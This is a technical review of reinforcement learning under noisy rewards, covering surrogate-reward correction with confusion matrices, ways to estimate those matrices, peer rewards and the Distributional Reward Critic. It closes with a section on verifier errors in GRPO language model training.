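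The determinant also exaggerates how much the correction increases the variance when there are many reward levels. Suppose that 30% of rewards in a task with 17 levels change to a level chosen uniformly at random. The determinant of C is then 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.0033, which makes 1/det(C)² about 90,000. But the mean observed reward is a linear function of the true reward with slope 0.7, so the correction subtracts a constant and divides by 0.7. The corrected reward has only about twice the variance of the observed reward.

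A better algorithm cannot entirely avoid the 1/J² factor. In *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy*, Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann (2017) study bandits, which are tasks with a single state and several actions, where the learner observes rewards through known error rates. In their main application, users randomly falsify their feedback to protect their privacy. Regret is the true reward lost by not always choosing the best action. Take two actions that succeed with probability 0.6 and 0.5. Without noise, their lower bound on regret after n choices is about 4.9 log n, for large n and any algorithm that does reasonably well on all such problems. With both error rates at 30%, the observed success rates are 0.54 and 0.50, and the bound rises to about 31 log n, which is 6.4 times as much and close to 1/J².

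The noise causes this problem, not the correction, because dividing by J widens the gap between good and bad actions by the same factor as it increases the variability of the surrogates.

### When the correction changes the best policy

An agent that learns from uncorrected rewards often reaches the same policy as one that learns from the true rewards. With two reward levels and class-conditional noise, the mean observed reward is a straight-line function of the true one, because a straight line can pass through any two points. The gradient formula for such noise implies that the best policy then stays the same if J is positive and all runs have the same length. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) contains a short proof for optimal control that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, leaves the best policy unchanged. The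 result also covers tasks that never end, since every policy then collects the same extra b / (1 − γ). Rad and colleagues argue that in language model training with one verdict per answer, noise with positive J therefore mainly changes how fast the model learns.

#### Runs of different lengths

The best policy can change when the agent can affect how long an episode lasts, as the dawdling robot can. Standard algorithms treat the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves and that gives a reward of 0 at every step. The noise adds b to every reward before the end, but not to those zeros. If b is positive, the agent gains by prolonging the episode, and if b is negative, as in CartPole, it gains by ending it.

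A very small b can be enough. If the robot waits one step before mopping, it earns FPR + γ (1 − FNR) on average instead of 1 − FNR, so waiting is better whenever

FPR > (1 − γ) (1 − FNR)

With γ at 0.99 and an FNR of 0.3, any FPR above 0.7% makes never finishing the best policy under the observed reward. This happens even when J is almost 0.7 and the signal looks strong.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found the same effect in imitation learning, where a program infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The inferred reward is always positive, and an agent can go back and forth between the ordinary states once before moving to the goal. At γ = 0.99, the direct route has the higher return only if the first step's reward is less than about 2% of the reward for stepping into the goal. They fix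 this by learning a reward for the end state instead of setting it to 0.

When the confusion matrix is known, a simpler remedy is to subtract b from each observed reward, which removes the incentive. Dividing by J as well only rescales the rewards and does not change the best policy. For rewards of 0 and 1, the agent therefore needs only the FPR to recover the right policy, provided that J is positive.

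#### Three or more levels

Three points need not lie on a straight line, so with three levels the noise can change the best policy even in a task with a single step. Suppose a repair firm's records rate each job as failed (0), adequate (1) or good (2), with these error rates:

| True level | Observed 0 | Observed 1 | Observed 2 | Mean observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
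| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Failed jobs have a higher mean observed reward than adequate ones. An agent that has to choose between a method that always fails and one that always does an adequate job will learn to fail, and more data will only confirm its choice. The determinant of this matrix is 0.28, so C is invertible, and the surrogates are −1.57 for an observed 0, 2.71 for an observed 1 and 2.36 for an observed 2. The averages are then right:

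true 0: 0.6 × (−1.57) + 0.4 × 2.36 = 0

true 1: 0.4 × (−1.57) + 0.6 × 2.71 = 1

true 2: 0.1 × (−1.57) + 0.1 × 2.71 + 0.8 × 2.36 = 2

An observed 1 has a higher surrogate than an observed 2 because failed jobs are never recorded as a 1, but 40% of them are recorded as a 2. The surrogate for a 2 has to be lower to offset those errors.

The policy can also be wrong when the mean observed rewards are in the right order. Suppose a sensor reports 0 and 2 correctly but reads half of the true 1s as 0, so the mean observed rewards are 0, 0.5 and 2. The agent chooses between a certain 1 and a 40% chance of a 2 (otherwise 0). The certain 1 is better, since the gamble is worth 0.8 on average. Under the observed reward, the gamble is still worth 0.8 but the certain option is worth only 0.5, so the agent prefers the gamble.

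With three reward levels, the mean observed reward can still be a linear function of the true reward r if the noise is regular enough. For Pong, where the rewards are −1, 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues use noise that swaps −1 and 1 with probability ω and leaves 0 alone, so the mean observed reward is (1 − 2ω) r. They test values of ω from 0.6 to 0.9, where the slope is negative and an agent trained on the observed rewards would learn to lose. With C known, the heaviest of these noise levels is the easiest to correct, because a sensor that is nearly always wrong is almost as informative as one that is nearly always right. The determinant is 1 − 2ω, so the factor 1/det(C)² is 25 at ω = 0.6 and 1.6 at ω = 0.9.

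With three reward levels, it also matters whether the agent corrects the rewards before or after averaging them. In the repair example, a method that always fails has a mean observed reward of 0.8. So does a method that does an adequate job 82% of the time and a good job otherwise, although its mean true reward is 1.18. A reward estimator trained on the observed rewards would predict 0.8 for both, and no later correction could separate them. An estimator trained on the surrogates would converge to 0 for the first method and 1.18 for the second.

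#### Error rates that differ between actions

Even with two reward levels and runs of one step, the correction can change which action looks best if the error rates depend on the action. Gajane and colleagues give each action its own known error rates. In online advertising, one of their examples, a missing click may mean that the user disliked the advertisement or that the network lost the message. If 10% of viewers click on one advertisement but half of those clicks get lost, its observed click rate is 5%. If 8% click on another and a tenth of those clicks get lost, its observed rate is 7.2%, so it looks better. Dividing each rate by the share of clicks that arrive restores the right order. The noise is no longer class-conditional, but the formula still works if the confusion matrix C is known for each action.

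### Mixing observed and surrogate rewards

The variance of the surrogates can make training unstable. Wang and colleagues suggest reducing it by learning from a weighted average of the observed and the surrogate reward,

(1 − w) r̃ + w r̂

With w = 1 the reward is unbiased, and smaller weights reduce the variance but bring back some of the bias. The paper calls this weight η, but applies it to the observed reward in the main text and to the surrogate in the pseudocode. The experiments that report η = 1 use only the surrogate, which agrees with the pseudocode.

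In the CartPole example, setting w = 0.5 cuts the variance from 9.3 to 3.9 but also the mean from 1 to 0.3. The mean stays positive, and the best policy stays the same, as long as w is above 0.29.

Mixing the surrogate reward with the observed one reduces variance but brings back bias. When the reward has only two levels, lowering the learning rate reduces variance just as well without adding bias, at least for plain Q-learning. Any function of a two-valued reward is a straight line, so the observed, mixed and surrogate rewards differ only in scale and by a constant. A smaller scale has the same effect as a lower learning rate. When the length of a run can vary, the wrong constant can change which policy is best, and the surrogate already has the correct one.

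With three levels, there is a real tradeoff. In the repair example, w = 0.5 gives mean rewards of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.85 for failed, adequate and good jobs, which is the right order. The agent needs about 2.6 times fewer samples than with the pure surrogate to tell a good job from an adequate one, but about 2.9 times more to tell an adequate job from a failed one. Below w = 0.17, failed jobs again have a higher mean reward than adequate ones.

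As a related remedy for classifiers, *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* suggests mixing C with the identity matrix before inverting it. This assumes less noise than C implies. For CartPole, a 20% share of the identity matrix raises J from 0.3 to 0.44 and lowers the larger surrogate from 5.67 to 3.55. The variance falls to 4.3 and the mean to 0.36. When C has a positive J, the mixed matrix's J stays above the identity's share, here 0.2, which keeps the surrogates bounded. This is most useful when C is an estimate, because a small error in a J close to zero has a large effect on the surrogates.

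## Estimating the confusion matrix from the observed rewards

Designers rarely know the error rates of their reward signal. Wang and colleagues estimate the confusion matrix from the observed rewards alone while the agent trains, and use it to compute the surrogate rewards. They rely on repeated observations, because if the agent takes the same action in the same state many times, the most common reward is probably the true one.

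### Voting on the true reward

The agent stores the observed rewards for each state-action pair, that is, each combination of a state and an action. Its first estimate of C is the identity matrix, which means no correction. Once it has enough rewards, it repeats three steps as new ones arrive:

1. For each pair, it takes the commonest stored reward as the true level and breaks ties at random.
2. For each level j, it pools the rewards of all the pairs with that vote. The share of these rewards at level k becomes the estimate of c_jk.
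3. It inverts the estimated matrix to get the surrogate rewards, and goes on learning from them.

Suppose that an agent has seen four pairs ten times each, with rewards of 0 (low) and 1 (high):

| Pair | High rewards | Low rewards | Vote | Average surrogate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | high | 1.09 |
| B | 7 | 3 | high | 0.91 |
| C | 3 | 7 | low | 0.18 |
| D | 1 | 9 | low | −0.18 |

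Pairs A and B have 5 low rewards out of 20, so the estimated FNR is 0.25. Pairs C and D have 4 high rewards out of 20, so the estimated FPR is 0.20. J is then 0.55, and the surrogates are 0.8 / 0.55 = 1.45 for an observed 1 and −0.2 / 0.55 = −0.36 for an observed 0.

The surrogate rewards average exactly 1 over A and B and exactly 0 over C and D. These averages would match the votes even if the votes were wrong, because the inversion chooses the surrogate rewards so that each group's average equals its voted reward, so the surrogate rewards can't be used to detect a wrong vote.

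### Too few observations per pair

Voting underestimates the noise when each pair has few samples. If a pair has been seen once, its only observed reward wins the vote, so its estimated error rate is 0. With a few more observations, the wrong reward is sometimes the most common by chance, and the procedure then counts the correct rewards as errors. The table gives the average estimate when the FPR and FNR are equal and the agent has seen every pair equally often.

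| True error rate | 1 observation | 3 observations | 5 observations | 10 observations | 50 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 16% | 18.6% | 19.9% | 20.0% |
| 30% | 0% | 21% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 30.0% |
| 40% | 0% | 24% | 29.8% | 35.3% | 39.5% |

Collecting more pairs does not reduce the bias, because it affects every pair. At a true rate of 30% and three observations per pair, the estimated J is 0.58 instead of 0.4. Actions with a true reward of 1 then receive 0.84 on average, and actions with a true reward of 0 receive 0.16.

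If the agent can change the length of a run, the leftover 0.16 is easily enough to make the cleaning robot prolong its runs, because at γ = 0.99 the limit is about 0.01. Ten observations per pair still leave 0.03, which is above that limit. Even when every vote is right, the estimated FPR has to be within about 0.004 of the true value, and getting its standard error that low takes about 13,000 observations of low-reward pairs.

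Wang and colleagues say that the agent should first collect enough rewards for every state-action pair, but their detailed pseudocode checks only the total number of stored rewards. An agent can reach the required total by visiting many pairs only once or twice each.

### What the observed rewards cannot reveal

The observed rewards cannot fully determine the confusion matrix, however much data the agent collects. Suppose the robot's sensor reads "clean" 70% of the time for one group of state-action pairs and 20% of the time for the other. If the first group has the high true reward, the sensor has an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.3. If the second group has it, the sensor has an FPR of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.8. Both explanations fit the data equally well, but their matrices have the same rows in opposite order and imply opposite policies. With M reward levels, the rows can be ordered in M! ways.

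Voting resolves the ordering by assuming that each true level is observed as itself more often than as any other level. With two levels, this means both error rates must be below one half, which is stricter than requiring a positive J. With an FPR of 0.05 and an FNR of 0.6, J is 0.35, so the observed reward is still a usable signal. But a mopped tile is observed as "dirty" 60% of the time, so the vote for every state-action pair comes out low, and the agent has no data for estimating the high level's row of the confusion matrix.

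The same row can be missing simply because the true reward is never −1. In CartPole, every true reward is +1, so no amount of data can show how often the sensor would misread a −1.

Random true rewards are a further obstacle, so Wang and colleagues restrict their estimation procedure to deterministic ones. If an action earns an observed 1 in 70% of trials, the true reward may always be 1 with a sensor that misses 30% of cases, or the sensor may be perfect and the action may succeed only 70% of the time. Suppose the sensor is perfect and two actions succeed with probability 0.8 and 0.2. The majority vote treats the minority outcomes as errors and estimates both error rates at 0.2, so the "corrected" averages are 1 and 0 instead of the true 0.8 and 0.2.

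Estimation is even harder when error rates vary between states. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a separate matrix for each state and pooling data only across that state's actions. In a state with two actions, the matrix uses data from only two state-action pairs, and if both have the same true reward, one row has no data.

### Noise that makes the wrong reward the commoner one

The experiments go up to noise levels at which voting should fail. Wang and colleagues define the noise weight ω by

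C = (1 − ω) I + ω N

where I is the identity matrix and N says where the corrupted rewards go. In their symmetric noise with two levels, N swaps the levels, so ω is the probability of a flip. At ω = 0.7 the wrong reward is more than twice as common as the right one.

With more levels, the vote can still work at a weight of 0.7. In one type of noise, which the paper calls "rand-all", each row of N consists of random numbers that add up to 1. Pendulum has 17 levels, so these numbers average 1/17. A typical true level is then observed correctly with probability 0.3 + 0.7/17 = 0.34 and as any other given level with probability 0.04, so the vote is usually right. In the "rand-one" type, each level can turn into only one other level. At ω = 0.7, that wrong level is observed more often than the true one, so the vote picks it.

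The CartPole results at 0.7 are therefore puzzling. DQN (deep Q-network, Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table) scored 17.2 out of 200 on the uncorrected rewards and 189.3 with estimated rates. The first score is low enough to suggest that most rewards flipped, so every pair's vote should settle on −1. Since the inversion always reproduces the votes, the surrogates should average −1 per step, and the agent should learn to drop the pole.

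Wang and colleagues also plot estimated error rates for true rates up to 0.9 and describe the estimates as converging very fast. With two reward levels, the minority reward cannot make up more than half of a pair's rewards, so the published steps cannot produce an estimate of 0.9. The experiments probably used other information, such as which reward was the true one, but the paper does not explain this. The results at 0.7 are therefore good evidence for the correction itself but poor evidence that voting can find the matrix.

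### Results in CartPole and Pendulum

Voting requires repeated visits to the same state, but states in CartPole and Pendulum are continuous. Wang and colleagues therefore divide CartPole into 80 cells and Pendulum into 16,000, and treat each cell as one state when they store rewards. On CartPole, they train five algorithms for 10,000 steps each: Q-learning, SARSA (which updates towards the value of the action taken next), the cross-entropy method (CEM, which samples many policies and moves towards the best of them), DQN and dueling DQN. They usually use three random seeds per setting, but ten for the learning curves with estimated rates. Scores are averages over the last 30 episodes.

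These are the CartPole scores at a noise weight of 0.7:

| Reward | Q-learning | CEM | SARSA | DQN | Dueling DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 56.6 | 19.2 | 12.6 | 17.2 | 11.8 |
| Observed, averaged | 71.1 | 16.1 | 13.2 | 15.6 | 14.7 |
| Surrogate, known C | 177.6 | 87.1 | 151.4 | 185.8 | 195.2 |
| Surrogate, estimated C | 172.1 | 83.0 | 174.4 | 189.3 | 191.3 |
| Surrogate, estimated C, averaged | 182.3 | 79.5 | 178.9 | 195.9 | 194.2 |

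The rows with averaging use the mean of past rewards, a simple form of Romoff and colleagues' idea. With averaging alone, four of the five algorithms score under 20, as expected when the mean itself has the wrong sign. Adding averaging to the surrogates raises four scores by 3 to 10 points and lowers CEM's by 3.5.

The correction matters much less at lower noise. At ω = 0.1, Q-learning's score fell from 170.0 on the observed rewards to 165.8 with a known matrix, and dueling DQN's fell from 187.8 to 181.4. At ω = 0.3, all five algorithms did better with the correction, but a known matrix raised DQN's score only from 173.4 to 175.3.

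Agents sometimes score higher with estimated matrices than with known ones. Wang and colleagues conjecture that adding noise and then removing its bias makes the agent explore more. The experiments used three seeds and the table has no error bars, so chance could explain gaps of a few points.

The Pendulum experiments used two algorithms for continuous actions, DDPG (an actor-critic method) and NAF (a form of Q-learning). Scores closer to zero are better. Under rand-all noise at ω = 0.1, NAF scored −4.48 on the observed rewards, −0.89 with a known matrix and −1.13 with an estimated one. At ω = 0.7, a known matrix improved NAF's score from −7.35 to −2.26. DDPG was trained under rand-one noise and gained less at the lower weights. At ω = 0.3, for example, an estimated matrix improved its score from −1.23 to −1.05. The paper gives no score for DDPG with an estimated matrix at ω = 0.7, where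 voting should pick the wrong level.

A separate test changed the noise during training in a small task with one rewarding state. The FPR and FNR went from 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.2 and 0.1 after 10,000 steps, and changed twice more by step 50,000. The agent's estimates tracked these changes because it stores a limited number of rewards and drops old ones. A smaller store lets the estimates adjust sooner but leaves fewer observations per pair for the vote.

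### Results in Atari games

Wang and colleagues tested seven Atari games with PPO, for 50 million steps each (30 million for Pong). Almost no game screen appears twice, so they treat 32 adjacent frames as a single state, keep the rewards of the latest 1,000 such states, and re-estimate C every 100 steps. These are the scores on five games:

| Noise weight | Reward | Alien | Carnival | Phoenix | MsPacman | Seaquest |
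|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Observed | 1,835 | 1,239 | 4,609 | 1,709 | 849 |
| 0.1 | Known C | 1,737 | 3,967 | 7,586 | 2,547 | 1,611 |
| 0.1 | Estimated C | 2,844 | 5,515 | 5,669 | 2,295 | 2,334 |
| 0.3 | Observed | 538 | 920 | 2,600 | 1,110 | 409 |
| 0.3 | Known C | 1,669 | 4,220 | 4,172 | 1,470 | 728 |
| 0.3 | Estimated C | 1,543 | 4,094 | 2,589 | 1,591 | 262 |
| 0.7 | Observed | 495 | 380 | 127 | 492 | 0 |
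| 0.7 | Known C | 1,806 | 4,089 | 4,970 | 1,448 | 493 |
| 0.7 | Estimated C | 1,618 | 4,529 | 2,792 | 1,917 | 329 |

Correction with the known matrix scored lower than no correction in one case, Alien at a noise level of 0.1. Correction with the estimated matrix scored clearly lower in Seaquest at 0.3 and slightly lower in Phoenix at 0.3. The other 27 corrected scores are higher than the uncorrected ones, often at least twice as high.

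The paper's headline gains for estimated matrices, 84.6% at weight 0.1 and 80.8% at 0.3, don't reflect this variety. They compare the sums of the five scores, so games with large scores dominate. Without Carnival, the gain at 0.3 falls to 29%. Each score is again based on three trained policies.

Grouping frames also breaks the condition that true rewards be deterministic. If 2 of 32 adjacent frames truly earn a point, the group's vote is 0 and the procedure counts both points as false positives. It would therefore estimate an FPR of about 6% even with a perfect sensor. There are almost no groups in which most frames earn points, so there is almost no valid data on the FNR. The matrices estimated in Atari were therefore probably inaccurate. Correcting rewards with a rough matrix can still help, for instance by removing most of the constant reward that noise adds to every frame.

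### A retest with fifty seeds

Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024) reran the surrogate method with 50 seeds per setting in *The Distributional Reward Critic Architecture for Perturbed-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, a revised version of the paper that retested the reward estimator. They used a version of CartPole with longer runs, so the scores are not comparable with those above.

| Task | Noise weight | No correction | Estimated C | Known C |
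|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.1 | 394 | 340 | 264 |
| CartPole | 0.2 | 313 | 364 | 382 |
| CartPole | 0.3 | 278 | 324 | 352 |
| CartPole | 0.4 | 252 | 252 | 228 |
| Pendulum | 0.3 | −157 | −154 | −147 |
| Pendulum | 0.5 | −166 | −168 | −188 |
| Pendulum | 0.7 | −323 | −348 | −291 |
| Pendulum | 0.9 | −786 | −943 | −1,192 |

The standard errors in CartPole are mostly about 25, so the loss at 0.1 with a known matrix is real and the gains in the middle are moderate. In Pendulum, the correction has little effect at first and later makes results worse.

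The Pendulum results make sense if the noise moves a reward to any other interval with equal probability. Such noise leaves the best policy unchanged when every run has the same length, so the correction can only rescale the rewards. At ω = 0.9 the signal shrinks to 0.04 of its original size, and the surrogates multiply every fluctuation by 23. Wang and colleagues' large gains come mostly from noise that reverses the sign of the reward, a kind of noise the retest did not include.

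### Expectation-maximisation

Voting throws away information by treating a pair with 6 high rewards out of 10 as confidently as one with 10 out of 10. Wang and colleagues compare their procedure to methods for combining the answers of unreliable crowd workers, and cite the classic one by Dawid and Skene (1979). Dawid and Skene estimated the error rates of several observers who classify the same cases when nobody knows the right answers. Their tool was expectation-maximisation (EM), which replaces votes by probabilities and alternates between two steps:

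- With the current error rates, compute for each pair the probability that its true reward is high.
- With these probabilities as weights, recompute the error rates and the share of pairs with a high true reward.

If EM starts from the vote-based estimates in the four-pair example (FNR 0.25, FPR 0.20, half of the pairs high), the probability of being truly high is 1.5% for pair C, which has 3 high rewards, and 99.7% for pair B, which has 7. The updated estimates are an FNR of 0.253 and an FPR of 0.200, so EM hardly changes the result with ten observations per pair.

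EM is more useful when observations are few. The unknowns are the FPR, the FNR and the share of truly high pairs. When the agent sees each pair three times, it can measure how often 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the rewards are high. These four frequencies add up to 1, so they give three independent numbers, just enough to solve for the three unknowns. With a 30% error rate and very many pairs, a maximum-likelihood fit would converge to 30%, while voting would converge to 21%. Two observations per pair are not enough for either method.

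EM shares the other limitations of voting. The fit is equally good with the levels swapped, so the starting point determines which ordering EM finds. EM also needs deterministic true rewards, because otherwise the pairs do not fall into two groups.

### A small trusted set

Someone who can measure the true reward in a few cases can avoid these ambiguities. Hendrycks and colleagues (2018) use a small set of examples with trusted labels to correct a classifier trained on badly corrupted labels. They first train a classifier on the corrupted labels, then average its predicted probabilities over the trusted examples of each true class. Each average becomes a row of the confusion matrix.

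For rewards, the simplest version is for a designer to check some cases of each true level and count how often each observed level occurs. This works at a noise weight of 0.7 as well as at 0.3, because the designer knows which reward is right. It also works when true rewards are random, because the designer checks individual outcomes and does not have to assume that a state-action pair always has the same true reward.

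The precision of the estimates depends on the number of trusted cases. With 50 trusted cases per level and true error rates of 30%, each estimated rate has a standard error of 0.065. J is 0.4 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.09, so the estimate of the factor 1/J, whose true value is 2.5, could easily fall between 2.0 and 3.2. Reducing the standard error of each rate to 0.01 takes 2,100 cases per level. The trusted cases must also resemble those the agent encounters in training, unless the noise is class-conditional.

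### Peer rewards

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision*, avoid estimating the matrix. They object that voting becomes inefficient when there are many states and actions, and that errors in the estimated matrix can build up over a run. From each observed reward they subtract another observed reward, r̃′, drawn at random from all state-action pairs:

r̃_peer = r̃ − ξ r̃′

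The parameter ξ sets the size of the penalty. The idea for the penalty comes from methods that score people's reports by their agreement with other people's reports, minus the agreement expected by chance.

With two levels and ξ = 1, the cancellation is easy to check. The mean observed reward is b + J · r, where b is the constant that the noise adds. The mean of r̃′ is b + J · r_avg, where r_avg is the average true reward of the sampled pairs. The difference is

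E[r̃_peer] = J · (r − r_avg)

so b disappears without anyone knowing the FPR or FNR. Only the sign of J matters, and the paper assumes that it is positive. That is a weaker condition than the one voting needs. With an FPR of 0.05 and an FNR of 0.6, voting fails but peer rewards still rank the actions correctly.

The formula contains a new constant, −J · r_avg, which does no harm if the length of runs is fixed or the task never ends. Wang, Guo and colleagues prove that in these cases Q-learning on peer rewards finds the best policy, with at most on the order of 1/J² times as many samples as it needs with true rewards. Where the agent can end the run, the new constant can change the best policy just as b could. It happens to do no harm in the cleaning robot example. If a third of the sampled pairs are mopping, mopping earns 0.33 and anything else −0.17, so the robot mops at once. In CartPole,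 r is always equal to r_avg, so with ξ = 1 the mean peer reward is zero at every step and gives the agent no reason to keep the pole up.

The CartPole experiments use ξ = 0.2 instead, and the paper finds reasonable performance for ξ between 0.1 and 0.4. At these settings the mean peer reward is simply the mean observed reward times 1 − ξ, so the subtraction corrects no bias. There is little bias to correct in any case. The noise flips rewards of +1 and −1 with probability e below one half, so the mean observed reward is positive throughout. The scores are averages over 10 seeds, for agents that learned for 10,000 steps:

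| Flip probability e | Observed reward | Surrogate reward | Peer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185.2 | 183.9 | 198.5 |
| 0.2 | 168.8 | 165.1 | 195.5 |
| 0.3 | 177.1 | 192.2 | 174.1 |
| 0.4 | 185.5 | 179.2 | 191.8 |

The agent scored about 195 with true rewards. Peer rewards were best in three of the four settings and also led to faster learning. At e = 0.1, the agent learned even faster with peer rewards than with true rewards. Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest that the random penalty breaks ties between states, encourages exploration or gives the rewards a more convenient scale.

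Their own test of tie-breaking gives little support to the first of these. It compares two states using two noisy reward observations of each. Plain rewards identified the better state in 54.6% of 10,000 trials and tied in 5.6%. Peer rewards were right in 58.0% and tied in 0.3%, but were also wrong more often (41.7% against 39.8%). Breaking every tie with a coin toss would make plain rewards right in 57.4% of trials and peer rewards in 58.2%, a difference of about one standard error.

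The random penalty also adds variance. If both error rates are 30% and half of all observed rewards are high, a peer reward with ξ = 1 needs about 2.2 times as many samples as a surrogate reward from a known matrix. Subtracting the average of many past rewards instead of one random reward would cancel b equally well and add almost no variance. With three or more reward levels, noise can put the mean rewards in the wrong order. Neither version can correct this, because both shift every mean by the same amount.

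### The Distributional Reward Critic

Voting per state-action pair doesn't work when states are continuous, because the agent almost never visits the same pair twice. Chen and colleagues instead train a neural network, the Distributional Reward Critic (DRC), to predict how often each reward level occurs in a given state and action. DRC also learns from similar states and actions, and it takes the most probable level as the true one.

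#### A confusion matrix for continuous rewards

Where Wang and colleagues round continuous rewards, Chen and colleagues use a generalised confusion matrix that keeps the finer detail. They divide the range of rewards into n intervals of width ℓ. A true reward in interval y moves to interval ỹ with the probability in row y and column ỹ of the matrix, and keeps its position within the interval:

r̃ = r + ℓ · (ỹ − y)

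For example, suppose rewards range from 0 to 10, with five intervals of width 2, numbered 0 to 4. A true reward of 3.4 lies in interval 1. If the noise moves it to interval 4, the agent observes 9.4. Chen and colleagues show that this model can approximate any noise that stays within the range, with an error of at most one interval width.

#### Training and recovery

The critic is a classifier. Its input is the state and action (and, in some versions, the next state), and its output is a probability for each interval. In the basic version it minimises the cross-entropy, −log p(ỹ), where p(ỹ) is the probability that it gave to the interval of the observed reward. With enough data, this loss is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the observed frequencies, which are the row of the confusion matrix for the true interval. The critic then takes the interval ŷ with the highest probability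 and shifts the observed reward back:

r̂ = r̃ + ℓ · (ŷ − ỹ)

If the critic predicts interval 1 in the example, the corrected reward is 9.4 + 2 × (1 − 4) = 3.4, which is the true reward. Every observation of the same pair gives the same result, so the corrected reward has no noise. This is a large advantage over surrogates, which equal the true reward only on average.

Chen and colleagues found that plain cross-entropy works badly when good rewards are rare, because the network learns the common intervals and neglects the rest. They therefore multiply each term of the loss by 1 + |ŷ − ỹ| / (n − 1), so observations farther from the current prediction get more weight, up to double. This weighting raised the average score across 12 noise settings from 852 to 2,127 on HalfCheetah and from 2,199 to 2,678 on Hopper. However, it also moves the minimum of the loss away from the observed frequencies,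 so a distant wrong interval that is more than half as common as the right one can overturn a correct prediction.

#### Unknown intervals

The basic critic requires the range of rewards and the number of intervals in the noise as inputs. A general version, GDRC, estimates both. It trains several critics with different numbers of intervals and compares their losses. In theory, the lowest achievable cross-entropy rises with the number of intervals until that number matches the number in the noise, and then stays level. The critics vote on where the loss levels off, and GDRC uses the winning critic.

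GDRC sets the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the rewards observed in the last 20 epochs. A longer window is harmful because early rewards are mostly low and keep the upper limit down while the agent improves. On HalfCheetah without noise, the agent scored 1,668 when GDRC used all past rewards and 2,698 when it used the 20-epoch window.

#### What the critic assumes

The central assumption is that, for each state and action, the agent observes the true interval more often than any other. Chen and colleagues call such noise mode-preserving. Voting needs the same condition. But because the critic does not invert a matrix, the error rates may differ between states as long as the right reward is the most common in each. If a state usually gives a wrong reward, the critic learns that reward instead.

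Noise can meet this condition and still change the best policy. In the repair firm's records from the previous section, failed jobs have a higher average rating than adequate ones, yet each true level is still recorded correctly more often than it is recorded as any other level. The critic would recover all three levels without knowing the error rates.

This approach fails when true rewards are random. Suppose a repair method fails 45% of the time and otherwise does an adequate job, so its mean true reward is 0.55. The firm records a 0 for 49% of the jobs, a 1 for 33% and a 2 for 18%, and the critic predicts 0. Surrogate rewards computed from the known confusion matrix would average 0.55, because inverting the matrix recovers the mean reward even when a method's true reward varies.

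#### Results

On the four simulated robots of the earlier retest, Chen and colleagues moved a share ω of the rewards to other intervals at random. They tried 6, 10 and 16 intervals and shares from 0.1 to 0.7, again with 50 seeds. These are the scores for 10 intervals and ω = 0.5:

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no correction | 2,188 | 948 | 1,464 | −42.4 |
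| Reward estimator | 2,104 | 1,166 | 1,727 | −77.8 |
| Surrogate reward, known C | 2,632 | 763 | 884 | −19.0 |
| DRC, intervals known | 2,687 | 2,279 | 2,238 | −5.4 |
| GDRC, nothing known | 2,664 | 2,259 | 2,170 | −20.5 |

The surrogate method is given the exact confusion matrix here and still does worse than plain PPO on two robots. Chen and colleagues give two possible reasons. The surrogate depends only on the observed reward, so it cannot use information from the state and action. The method also has a scaling parameter that they could not tune for each robot.

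Compared with PPO and the reward estimator, GDRC scored best, or within 5% of the best, in 44 of the 48 settings. Three of the four exceptions are at ω = 0.1, where the reward estimator did better on HalfCheetah or Walker2d. The experiments used exactly the type of noise that the critic assumes. Even at ω = 0.7, the correct interval was probably still the most common, because the errors were spread over at least five others.

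CartPole is harder because it has only two reward levels. DRC scored 455 at ω = 0.1 and 332 at 0.4, compared with 394 and 252 without correction. In Pendulum, which has 17 reward intervals, DRC still scored −149 at ω = 0.7, while DDPG without correction scored −323. At 0.9 the correct interval is only slightly more common than the others, and DRC's score fell to −438.

Chen and colleagues also tested noise that does not move rewards between intervals, such as Gaussian noise. By their count, GDRC was best or within 5% of the best in 10 of 12 comparisons, and the reward estimator in 7. Without any noise, GDRC, the estimator and PPO performed similarly on most robots. The critics add little computing time. An average run on the robots took 34 minutes with GDRC and 26 with plain PPO.

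## Correcting verifier errors in language model training

A language model that gets one right-or-wrong verdict per answer cannot collect extra reward by making a run longer. Methods that correct for the verifier's false positive and false negative rates therefore have less distortion to remove than in control tasks, and the training algorithm can cancel the correction.

### Group relative policy optimisation

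In each step of training with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to a prompt, the verifier marks them, and an update makes the accepted answers more likely. For a maths problem, the verifier is often a program that extracts the final answer from a specified place in the text and compares it with a stored solution.

GRPO, the widely used algorithm that Kim and colleagues build on, has no critic and standardises the rewards within each group of answers. If the observed rewards of a group have mean m and standard deviation s, the advantage of answer i is

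Aᵢ = (r̃ᵢ − m) / (s + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update follows the average of Aᵢ ∇ log π(answer i | prompt). If the verifier accepts 2 of 8 answers, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one −0.58.

Most versions add two restraints. Clipping stops an update from pushing an answer's probability further once it has moved by a set proportion, often 20%. The KL penalty subtracts β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Dr.GRPO, a variant, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

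### Random errors and the speed of learning

Rad and colleagues work out how class-conditional noise affects GRPO on a single prompt. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is wrong. The verifier accepts a random answer with probability

q = (1 − FNR) − J p

and the standard deviation of the observed reward is σ = √(q(1 − q)). The average rewards of correct and wrong answers differ by J, so after standardisation their average advantages differ by J / σ. With a learning rate η, the probability of a wrong answer then changes at the rate

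dp/dt = −η (J / σ) p² (1 − p)²

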